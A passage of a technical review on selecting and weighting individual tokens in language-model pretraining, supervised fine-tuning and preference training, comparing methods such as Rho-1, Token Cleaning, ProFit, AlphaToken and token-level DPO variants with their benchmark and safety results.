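Selective language modelling, which trains a model only on tokens scored as useful, began in pretraining. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 held-out tokens. The loss fell from high to low for only 26% of these held-out tokens. It stayed low for 51%, so the model had little left to learn from them, while it stayed high for 11%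 and rose for 12%.

Their method, Rho-1, tries to find the learnable tokens in three steps. The first is to train a reference model on a small, high-quality dataset, in this case 0.5 billion tokens of curated and synthetic maths. The reference model then reads the large corpus, which gives a reference loss for every token. Finally, the main model trains on the corpus, but only on the tokens in each batch with the highest excess loss:

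$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(y_t) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \big(-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

Here is how the score would treat three tokens from the forty-token refusal, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Model's probability | Reference model's probability | Loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "your", already learned | 95% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
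| a misspelt street name, unlearnable | 0.1% | 0.12% | 6.91 | 6.73 | 0.18 |
| "I", learnable | 1% | 70% | 4.61 | 0.36 | 4.25 |

The misspelled street name has the highest loss, but it ranks far below "I" by excess loss because the reference model can't predict the misspelling either.

Rho-1 kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. Average accuracy on nine maths tests was 38.1% for TinyLlama, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same corpus, and 66.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 55.8%. After both versions of each model received the same fine-tuning on maths problems with tools, the version trained on selected tokens led by 6.2 points for TinyLlama and 2.7 points for Mistral-7B, on a slightly different set of tests.

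The comparison is not entirely fair, because Rho-1 used the curated data to choose tokens, while the baseline had no access to that data. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web text itself and used its loss and entropy to filter out noisy tokens, the gain was at most 3.3 points. Much of the original improvement therefore probably came from using the curated data to identify the tokens that mattered for maths tests. The main experiments also lack a control that masks the same number of tokens at random.

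If only a quarter of tokens have a loss that clearly falls, the 60% that the mask keeps must include many that the model already predicts well. The mask therefore works more by dropping the least promising tokens than by isolating a few critical ones.

Masud and Parvez traced emergent misalignment using a score that is also an excess loss, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. They masked the highest-scoring tokens to remove a behaviour, whereas Rho-1 trains on such tokens to strengthen one. A high excess loss marks what the reference model has learned, including any unwanted behaviour.

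### Choosing a reference for instruction data

*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to instruction data. It treats token selection as a noisy-label problem, because ordinary SFT labels every response token as worth learning and some of those labels are wrong. The method again scores each token by its excess loss, the difference between its loss under the base model and under a reference model. It ranks tokens across the whole dataset instead of within each example, so it can drop every token in a poor example and keep nearly all of them in a good one.

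The simpler version of the method uses a fixed reference model, the base model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The "self-evolving" version splits the data into five parts. The model trains on all tokens of the first part, then scores the tokens in the second part and trains on the best-scoring 60%, and repeats this for the remaining parts. The last reference model is the final model.

Pang and colleagues also derive a condition for when cleaning should help. Let $M$ be the number of tokens, $\hat{r}$ the share kept, and $\eta$ and $\hat{\eta}$ the share of wrong labels before and after cleaning. Cleaning gives a better bound on the error, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, if

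$$\eta - \hat{\eta} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat{r}}} - 1\right)$$

The left side is the benefit of fewer wrong labels, and the right side is the harm from having fewer tokens. With ten million tokens, 60% kept and $\delta = 0.05$, the right side is about 0.0003, so cleaning helps if it corrects a net 0.03% of the labels. With 10,000 tokens, it would have to correct 0.9%. By this inequality, cleaning any large dataset helps even if it corrects only a small fraction of the labels. However, the derivation treats tokens as independent draws, which tokens of the same response are not, and nobody can observe the true labels.

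A reference model costs time to train. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, do without one by comparing the model with its own past:

$$\text{REL}(y_t) = -\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big)$$

This retrospective excess loss is high for tokens the model has improved at predicting since fine-tuning began. At the first step the two models are identical, so every token scores zero and the selection is close to random. A token the model has not started to learn also scores low, even if it is learnable. Qin and colleagues therefore rescale the score to 0–1 and average it with the share of the token's attention that goes to the prompt in one of the model's deeper layers. They keep the top 60% of tokens in each example, or 80% for their largest model.

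Both studies draw 50,000 examples from the same five instruction datasets and include a random mask. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for Pang and colleagues and ten for Qin and colleagues, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. For Token Cleaning, the table shows the better of the two versions.

| Study and model | All tokens | Random tokens | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning | ssToken |
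|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 | |
| Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 55.2 | |
| Qin and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

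Dropping a random 20–40% of the tokens costs at most a point. As with the random masks in reinforcement learning, this means that the tokens are largely redundant. Unlike there, a good score does clearly beat a random mask on the Llama models, by two to three and a half points. On Qwen-2.5-7B, choosing by excess loss was no better than choosing at random. (The two papers report gains of up to 6.3% and 4.3% over training on all tokens, but these are relative; the largest is 3.1 points.)

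The gains in average score are narrow. In Qin and colleagues' run on Llama-3.2-3B, 85% of Rho-1's total gain over full training came from one benchmark, TyDiQA, where the score rose from 39.5 to 50.5. TyDiQA tests reading comprehension in several languages and scores each answer by its overlap with a reference, so some of the increase may reflect shorter or better-formatted answers. Scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed.

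TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model chooses true statements over popular misconceptions, is the benchmark closest to alignment. In Qin and colleagues' results, selecting tokens by excess loss moved truthfulness further in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning, which was up for both Llama models and down for both Qwen models. The 7B Qwen model scored 56.3 before training, 50.5 after training on all tokens and 46.1 with Token Cleaning. Fine-tuning raised TyDiQA scores in all four models, and selection raised them further. On these two tests, selection amplified the effect that fine-tuning already had, so a developer should not expect it to filter out a bad influence that the reference model has also absorbed.

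A stronger reference model does not necessarily help either. When Pang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score tokens for the 3B model, Token Cleaning's TyDiQA score was 39.2, compared with 52.6 when they used the small reference model trained on their own data. The larger model was much better at general knowledge, but its own TyDiQA score was only 21.6.

Some evidence suggests that a small minority of tokens could be enough. Training on the top 20% of tokens by ssToken's score gave a better average than training on all tokens for both Llama models, but a worse one for Qwen-2.5-14B. Qin and colleagues report results for random masks only at 60% and 80%, so it is unclear how a random 20% would have performed.

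### Masking improbable tokens

*ProFit* uses a simpler rule, which needs neither a reference model nor a fixed share of tokens to keep. It masks every token to which the current model gives a probability below a threshold $\tau$:

$$w_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > \tau\big]$$

The mask changes as the model learns. Its rationale is that a question has many acceptable answers but the dataset usually contains only one, so an unexpected word in the reference answer is often just one of several that would have worked. To check this, the study had Gemini 3 Pro sort the tokens of several reference answers into core tokens, which carry the reasoning, and trivial tokens, which another wording could replace. Under Qwen3-4B, core tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most low-probability tokens were trivial.

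The training data was 2,000 examples with high reward scores. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of maths, science and instruction following.

| Model | Before training | All tokens | High-entropy tokens | Probable tokens (ProFit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
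| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The gains are large for Qwen3 and negligible for the other two models. Most of the 11-point gain on Qwen3-4B comes from avoiding the damage caused by ordinary SFT, which reduced its score on grade-school maths from 82.5% to 55.4%. Training on probable tokens instead raised the score to 87.6%. This fits Diao and colleagues' finding that tokens contradicting a confident prediction cause much of the harm to a model's existing abilities.

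ProFit's mask gives only partial protection. Further SFT cut the instruction-following score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through alignment training, from 69.3% to 62.0%, and with the mask the score still fell to 63.8%. The main experiments include the reverse mask, which trains only on improbable tokens and did worse than ordinary SFT at every threshold. They don't include a random mask, so they leave open how much of the benefit would come from any reduction in training on this data.

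#### Why reinforcement learning seems to disagree

*ProFit* discards the tokens that several reinforcement learning studies found most influential. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because those studies often use "influential" to mean having a large gradient, and *ProFit* agrees that improbable tokens have large gradients. It proves a lower bound on the parameter gradient proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, if the parameters can move every logit independently. Shen and colleagues state the opposite, that easy tokens have much larger gradients and leave the hard ones with too little influence on training. This contradicts the softmax formula for individual tokens, though easy tokens could still dominate the total gradient because there are so many of them.

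The more important difference is in who wrote the improbable token and what happens to it. Suppose a model starts a concluding sentence with "Therefore" 90% of the time and "Hence" 10% of the time, and that both lead to equally good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model's samples push the logit of "Hence" up by 0.9 in a tenth of cases and down by 0.1 in the other nine tenths, all multiplied by the same average reward weight. The pushes cancel:

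$$0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$$

If "Hence" led to better answers, its pushes would have more weight and its probability would rise. The reward therefore separates rare tokens that matter from those that don't, at least on average.

SFT has no such filter. If "Hence" appears half the time in the dataset, the average push is $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and it continues until the model also writes "Hence" half the time. When there is only one reference answer, each update lowers the probability of all the other acceptable wordings.

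More reference answers should reduce this problem, but in a pilot experiment three answers per question brought only small gains on some maths tests, and the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 34.1% to 33.5%. *ProFit* attributes these results to conflicting gradients. Three answers may also be too few to represent the range of acceptable wordings, and they still reflect their authors' habits.

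The entropy mask results are more direct evidence that the two settings differ. Wang and colleagues' top-20% result in reinforcement learning did not hold in ProFit's supervised fine-tuning experiments, where training on high-entropy tokens changed the average by less than a point on four models and lowered it by almost two points on the fifth. A cleaner test would apply the same mask to two sets of correct answers, one written by the model being trained and one from another source.

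Refusals cause problems for a probability mask, as they do for the masks used in reinforcement learning. If a model that usually complies gives a probability of 1% to "I", the first token of a refusal, ProFit would mask that token at a threshold of 10%, one of the values in the study. The rest of the refusal is easier to predict once "I" is there, so the model would train mainly on continuing refusals that it rarely starts. This training might still teach it to refuse, because the weights are shared, but the evidence from maths gives no reason to count on that. Selecting tokens by excess loss would keep "I" if the reference model had learned to refuse.

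### A token's effect on later tokens and old abilities

The scores so far depend on a token's own probability or attention. AlphaToken, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates what training on the token would do to the model. In simplified form, its value is

$$\Phi_t = \big\langle g_t,\, \nabla J_{\text{target}} \big\rangle + \lambda \big\langle g_t,\, F(\theta - \theta_0) \big\rangle$$

The gradient $g_t$ contains the token's own loss gradient and the part of later tokens' gradients that flows back through position $t$. $J_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on 32 held-out examples of the target task, so the first term is high if training on the token would improve that task. The second term is high if training on the token would move the parameters back towards their original values $\theta_0$. $F$ gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the original model's predictions.

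Computing a full gradient for every token would be far too expensive, but the inner products don't require it. In a linear layer, the gradient of a token's loss is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input $h_t$ and the error signal $\delta_t$ that comes back to it. For a training token $t$ and a held-out token $v$, this gives

$$\langle \nabla \ell_t, \nabla \ell_v \rangle = \langle \delta_t, \delta_v \rangle \, \langle h_t, h_v \rangle$$

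Training on either token therefore improves the model's prediction of the other if the model represents their contexts similarly and its predictions for both need correcting in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues compute this effect for the last three layers and track a token's influence over the next 32 positions.

One study fine-tuned three models on programming problems, training on half of the response tokens. The overall score is the mean of the score on a coding test and the average score on four general tests.

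| Model | All tokens | Token Cleaning | ssToken | AlphaToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.5 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.9 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 72.6 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the coding score was slightly lower than with all tokens (44.0 against 44.6), so the whole improvement came from keeping general abilities that ordinary fine-tuning had reduced. On Gemma-3-4B, both coding and general abilities improved. Without the effect on later tokens, Gemma's overall score fell by 1.5 points, mostly on coding. Without the pull towards the original parameters, it fell by only 0.15, because better coding largely made up for weaker general abilities.

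Liu and colleagues ran their random control on Gemma-3-4B. The model scored 7.4 points lower when trained on a random half of the tokens than when trained on AlphaToken's half, and 13.6 points lower when trained on the lowest-ranked half. This is strong evidence that the ranking is informative. But the model also scored about three points lower with the random half than with all tokens, a much larger drop than in the other two studies. This could be due to the smaller share of tokens, training for three epochs instead of one, or the narrower target task. Part of AlphaToken's lead over random selection may depend on the same settings.

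### Training on the prompt

The most common loss mask in SFT is so standard that few people think of it as token selection: it removes the loss on the user's prompt. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), tested this choice by giving prompt tokens a weight $\lambda_p$ and response tokens a weight $\lambda_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda_r \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

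$N$ is the number of tokens with a nonzero weight. The experiments covered every combination of six values from 0 to 1 for the two weights, except both zero, on five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs.

The usual setting, with $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 model-dataset pairs. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on a dataset of 52,000 machine-written examples, where the average score rose from 53.2 to 64.0 with $\lambda_p = 0.6$ and $\lambda_r = 0.4$.

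These figures overstate the case against the usual mask because they compare it with the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks. If all 35 were equally good and ranked by chance, any given setting would have about a 65% chance of never ranking first in the 15 pairs. The median gain was 1.2 points, which is small for the best of 35 settings. In six pairs the gain was between 3 and 11 points, which selection among noisy runs is less likely to explain.

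Chatterjee and colleagues also argue that ignoring the prompt is suboptimal, because a nonzero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. But only 5 of the 35 settings ignore the prompt, and one of those 5 was best in the other 32 combinations, which is more than chance would predict. Those 5 settings are also nearly equivalent, because they differ only in the overall scale of the loss, which common optimizers largely cancel out.

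Prompt tokens may at least help in some circumstances. Chatterjee and colleagues report that two earlier studies found a benefit when responses were short compared with prompts, or when there were few examples. In those cases, prompts contain much of the available text, and the model can learn from it because the same parameters process prompts and responses. Training on prompts alone often improved instruction following over the base model. The best response weight averaged 0.43 on the test of following precise instructions and 0.64 on the test of conversational quality.

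In safety data, the prompt in a refusal example is the harmful request, so including the prompt in the loss teaches the model to write such requests as well as to refuse them. These experiments don't cover this effect.

### Fewer tokens, fewer examples and less compute

Papers on token selection often call it data-efficient, which can mean that fewer tokens count toward the loss, that the developer needs fewer examples, or that training takes less compute. The methods here reduce the number of tokens that count toward the loss. Token Cleaning's best results used 60% of the response tokens, but those tokens came from all 50,000 examples. Someone still had to write or generate every response in full, because the masked tokens are necessary as context and a developer can't score a token before it exists.

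Training on fewer examples is a separate choice from selecting tokens within them. In Pang and colleagues' baselines, training on all tokens of 10,000 examples picked for quality gave 75–81% of the improvement that all 50,000 gave, depending on the model, with a fifth of the data and training time. Liu and colleagues' comparison includes LESS, which selects whole examples by the similarity of their gradients to those of the target task. For Gemma-3-4B trained on maths problems, LESS had a better overall score than every token-selection method except AlphaToken.

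Masking saves little or no computing by itself. Qin and colleagues point out that masked tokens still go through the forward pass, so their method takes slightly longer than ordinary SFT, and methods with a reference model take considerably longer. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much computing as a full training step. On that basis, the fixed version of Token Cleaning needs about 1.9 times the computing of ordinary SFT: 0.2 to train the reference on a fifth of the data, 0.67 for two models to score all of it, and 1 for the final training. AlphaToken took 7.3 hours per epoch on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 5.9 for Token Cleaning. Kowsher and Chen's approach differs because it also restricts the positions through which gradients flow back.

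A selective method can still save compute if the model learns faster. Rho-1 reached its baseline's maths accuracy 5 to 10 times sooner, after perhaps 1.5 to 3 billion tokens instead of 15 billion. Training the reference model for three passes over its data adds the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens, and scoring adds 0.5 to 1 billion. With these included, Rho-1 used 23–37% of the baseline's compute. This result comes from continued pretraining on a noisy web corpus, with a curated dataset to guide the selection. Instruction datasets are smaller and cleaner, and none of the fine-tuning studies shows a comparable saving.

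Alignment examples, such as refusals checked by an expert, are often scarce. To test whether token selection reduces the number needed, an experiment would have to vary both the number of examples and the share of tokens selected, compare selection with a random mask at each dataset size, and measure refusals as well as performance on general benchmarks.

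## Token weights in preference training

In preference training, a person or another model labels one of two responses as better. The label applies to the whole response, but the reason for it may lie in a few tokens. For example, a rejected maths solution can contain nine correct steps and one wrong one, and ordinary DPO lowers the probability of all ten. A growing number of methods estimate which tokens account for the label and train mostly on those.

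### The token form of DPO

DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(s)$, where $s$ measures how far the model has come to favour the preferred response. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, $s$ also splits into token terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{\,+} - \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,-}\Big), \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

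The term $\hat r_t$ is the token's implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the token more likely. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $-\sigma(-s)$, which depends only on the pair as a whole. Every token in the pair therefore gets the same multiplier, $\beta\sigma(-s)$, apart from the sign.

Suppose the preferred answer to a question about a medicine is "Take two tablets a day" and the rejected answer is "Take nine tablets a day", with one token per word. "Take" has the same context in both answers, so its two gradients cancel exactly. The contexts also match at the second position, where the logit gradient is $e_{\text{two}} - p$ for the preferred token and $-(e_{\text{nine}} - p)$ for the rejected one. These add up to $e_{\text{two}} - e_{\text{nine}}$, so the update raises the logit of "two" and lowers that of "nine" by the same amount, whatever their probabilities.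 The words "tablets a day" follow different text in the two answers, so their gradients cancel only to the extent that the model represents the two contexts alike.

If training raises the probability of "two" from 30% to 60%, lowers that of "nine" from 10% to 2%, and changes nothing else, then with $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.16. The margin $s$ is therefore 0.23, and the multiplier for all ten tokens falls from 0.05 to 0.044.

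Giving every token the same multiplier does little harm when the two responses share most of their words, because the shared words mostly cancel in the loss. But independently written responses usually diverge within a few words, and after that no token has an exact counterpart in the other response. The loss then penalises correct facts in the rejected response with the same multiplier as its mistakes.

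### Early methods: contrasting two models

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the decisive token in wrong maths solutions. They had the model complete each solution 64 times from every token. They defined the critical token as the first from which every completion fails, provided that completions from all later tokens succeed less than 5% of the time. They found a critical token in each of 100 wrong solutions to competition problems, and in 87 of them it was not the error that human annotators had marked. For grade-school problems, the two differed in 65 out of 100 solutions.

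When the model had to choose a different token in place of the critical one, about 30% of first attempts succeeded, and over 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. The second figure nearly follows from the definition of a critical token, because if every completion from the previous token had failed, that token would itself have been the critical one.

Sampling 64 completions per token is too expensive for a training set. Their method, cDPO, instead trains one copy of the model on correct solutions ($\pi_+$) and one on wrong solutions ($\pi_-$), and scores each token of a wrong solution by

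$$\log s_t = (1+\alpha)\log \pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \alpha \log \pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and $Z$ is a normalising constant. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong solutions and unusual in correct ones, and cDPO concentrates the penalty there. It outperformed other DPO variants on both kinds of problem, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

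Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, drop most tokens altogether. Their method, SePO, first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO on part of the data. It then scores each token by

$$s(y_t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{oracle}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is an excess loss with the oracle as the reference model. The main model trains on the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. SePO beat the competing methods on three benchmarks, and an oracle could select tokens for a model up to 16.8 times its size. Its loss also averages over the selected tokens and drops DPO's reference model, so token selection may not account for the whole gain.

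SePO's score is the implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, and Yang and colleagues' derivation shows why this can't be the only valid measure of a token's importance. In the derivation, a token's true reward is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + V_t - V_{t+1}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model and $V_t$ is the future value it expects before token $t$. When we add up a whole response, the $V$ terms cancel except for the first, which is the same for both responses. Many divisions of the reward among tokens therefore fit the same preference labels equally well.

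To motivate token selection, one paper used GPT-4 to assign a reward to each token in 1,000 examples. In preferred responses to instructions, the 35.6% of tokens with the highest rewards accounted for 80% of the total reward. The reward was unevenly distributed, but most of it was spread over about a third of the tokens rather than a few decisive words.

The strongest safety result comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, a method first released in 2024. It keeps all the tokens but multiplies each implicit reward by a weight:

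$$w_t = \exp\Big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\Big(\log \frac{\pi_+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\Big)\Big)$$

The clamp limits the log-ratio to the range from −0.5 to 1.5, and $\mu$ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. Weights therefore run from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones. They are based on importance sampling, which reweights the available data to imitate an ideal dataset, here one where every token has the same expected reward.

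The two contrasting models can be the same model with opposite prompts ("You are a harmless Assistant" and its reverse), one model fine-tuned on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, or two models trained with DPO, with the preference labels swapped for one of them. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that the classifier Llama Guard judged safe.

| Model and preference data | DPO | Contrast by prompt | Contrast by SFT | Contrast by DPO |
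|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Anthropic-HH | 56.7 | 55.9 | 81.4 | 92.6 |
| Mistral-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81.2 | 80.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH | 63.3 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 92.6 |

The contrast by DPO also raised helpfulness scores 0.1 to 0.8 points above ordinary DPO's, while the other two contrasts lowered them in some cases. With equal weights, Llama-2-7B gave safe answers 74.9% of the time on the first dataset, so the weights make the difference. It's less clear that they work because they emphasize the right tokens. The control with random weights scored only 21%, but its weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. If they were drawn uniformly, a quarter of them were negative and pushed their tokens in the wrong direction. Shuffling the real weights among the tokens of each response would be a fairer test.

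### Training on the start of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that measured shallow safety alignment, tested a much simpler rule in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut off the end of both responses in every pair and trained on what was left. In one set of experiments, they trained reward models, which score whole responses, and measured how often the models ranked the preferred response first on the benchmark RewardBench. In another, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's.

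| Share of each response kept | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork data | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback data | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow data | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reward model, human-written SHP data | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| DPO, win rate | 23.9 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
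| DPO, length-controlled win rate | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

Training on half of each response matched full training in most rows, but the totals don't show some large changes within categories. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. With a quarter of each response, the Skywork reward model lost only two points on the safety questions, which is expected if the first words of an answer show whether it is a refusal. The model trained on the RLHFlow data lost about six.

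The DPO result is weak evidence of any concentration, because full training had raised the win rate only from 22.4% to 23.9%, which left little improvement for truncation to preserve.

The experiments also never trained on only the second half of each response, or on a random half of its tokens. Random masks worked nearly as well as full training in several of the SFT and RLVR studies, so good results from the first half don't show that its tokens matter more than the others. In the medicine example, the first 40% of each answer is "Take two" or "Take nine", which is enough to distinguish the doses. The first 40% would not be enough if the answers discussed the medicine first and gave the dose at the end.

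### Recent ways to set the weights

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces TI-DPO, which gives extra weight to tokens near the middle of a response. The method measures how strongly each token's input vector affects the highest logit at the last position, then mixes this score with a bell curve centred on the middle token. The curve is meant to offset a reported tendency of language models to neglect the middle of long texts. A further loss term pulls the model's own answers towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one.

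The gradient score measures each token's influence on the prediction of one final token, which may be a full stop, and does not depend on which response people preferred. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average over six categories was 60.7 for the full method, 58.5 without the bell curve, and 56.6 with uniform weights. More than half of the full method's advantage over uniform weights therefore depended on the bell curve, which ignores what the tokens are.

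*GAW-PO* (October 2026) uses gradients to compare each rejected token with the preferred behaviour. If the gradient that would make a rejected token more likely points the same way as the gradient of the preferred response, then penalising that token would also damage the preferred response. The method computes

$$a_t = \max\big(\langle g_t^-, g_{\text{pair}}^+\rangle,\; \langle g_t^-, g_{\text{all}}^+\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{u} |a_{u}|}\Big)$$

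where $g_{\text{pair}}^+$ comes from the preferred response in the same pair and $g_{\text{all}}^+$ is an average over the dataset. Preferred tokens keep a weight of 1. Because the ratio inside $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, the weights of rejected tokens can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. The method therefore halves the overall penalty and redistributes the rest fairly gently.

A control separates the effect of weakening the penalty on rejected tokens from the effect of choosing which tokens to penalize. At $\beta = 0.002$, a setting that lets the model move far from its starting point, ordinary DPO lost almost all its performance. Giving every rejected token the average weight, 0.489, restored the mean score on eleven benchmarks to 45.7. Random weights gave 44.5, and gradient-based weights gave 47.8. Most of the recovery therefore came from the weaker penalty. Choosing tokens added two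 points, over half of which came from a single coding benchmark.

In the paper's main comparison, at $\beta = 0.1$, *GAW-PO* scored one point higher than DPO, but it used a learning rate five times as high. When both used the same rate, they performed similarly at large values of $\beta$, and *GAW-PO*'s best result was still above DPO's best.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, change the preference model instead of adding weights to DPO. They treat the label as a separate comparison at each position:

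$$P(y_t^+ \succ y_t^-) = \sigma\big(S(y_{<t}^+, y_t^+) - S(y_{<t}^-, y_t^-)\big)$$

Here $S$ estimates the value of choosing a token given the preceding text, and a correction term accounts for one response already being better by that point. Each position has its own margin and therefore its own multiplier. The loss stops at the end of the shorter response.

Pairing tokens by position works when "two" and "nine" are in the same position in their answers. But if the preferred answer began "Take two" and the rejected one began "You should take nine", the method would compare "Take" with "You" and "two" with "should". Even so, the better of its two versions had a higher average than DPO on six benchmarks, with 61.0 versus 59.3 for Mistral-7B and 70.5 versus 66.2 for Llama-3-8B.

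In Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, the weights change during training. A small network reads the size of each token's implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position, and outputs a weight $c_t$. The weights average 1 in each response. The derivation treats the implicit reward as a true reward $r_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that minimise the noise for a given amount of signal are then

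$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The implicit reward varied more at high-entropy positions (a rank correlation of 0.86), so the formula gives these positions less weight for the same reward. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' entropy mask for RLVR kept only high-entropy positions.

Zhao and colleagues' equations imply that a large weight keeps a token closer to the reference model, although the researchers interpret it as allowing the token to move further away. With a separate KL penalty $\beta_t$ at each position, the token's reward is $\beta_t$ times its log-ratio, so its weight in the loss should be $\beta_t/\beta$, which is large where the penalty is strict. The method may still work because a large weight also enlarges the token's gradient.

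### Whether the methods choose the same tokens

On the medicine pair, several of the methods would probably single out "nine", because it is typical of the rejected answers, DPO lowers its probability, and its gradient conflicts with that of "two". TI-DPO's bell curve would peak at "tablets". The rules can differ more on longer responses, since truncation keeps the beginning, TI-DPO gives more weight to the middle, and *GAW-PO* weights all preferred tokens equally. Measuring the agreement directly would require running every scoring rule on the same pairs.

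Benchmark scores give only indirect evidence. The table shows averages from studies that tested the same methods on different models, data and benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and model | DPO | TIS-DPO | TI-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO study, average of three models | 57.7 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| *TokenRatio*, Mistral-7B | 59.3 | 59.7 | |
| *TokenRatio*, Llama-3-8B | 66.2 | 66.8 | |
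| *GAW-PO*, OLMo-3-7B | 41.0 | 41.3 | 40.9 |

TIS-DPO's lead over DPO was 3.4 points in the first study but at most 0.6 in the others. TI-DPO ranked first initially but slightly behind DPO when another group ran it, although that group left out the method's additional loss term. If these rules all identified the same decisive tokens, their ranking should be more stable.

### Response length

Models that judge answers tend to prefer longer ones, so a training method can raise its win rate by making answers longer. Length-controlled win rates estimate the result at equal length. Zhao and colleagues report both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2:

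| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 1,837 |
| SimPO | 37.0 | 41.2 | 1,825 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 1,882 |
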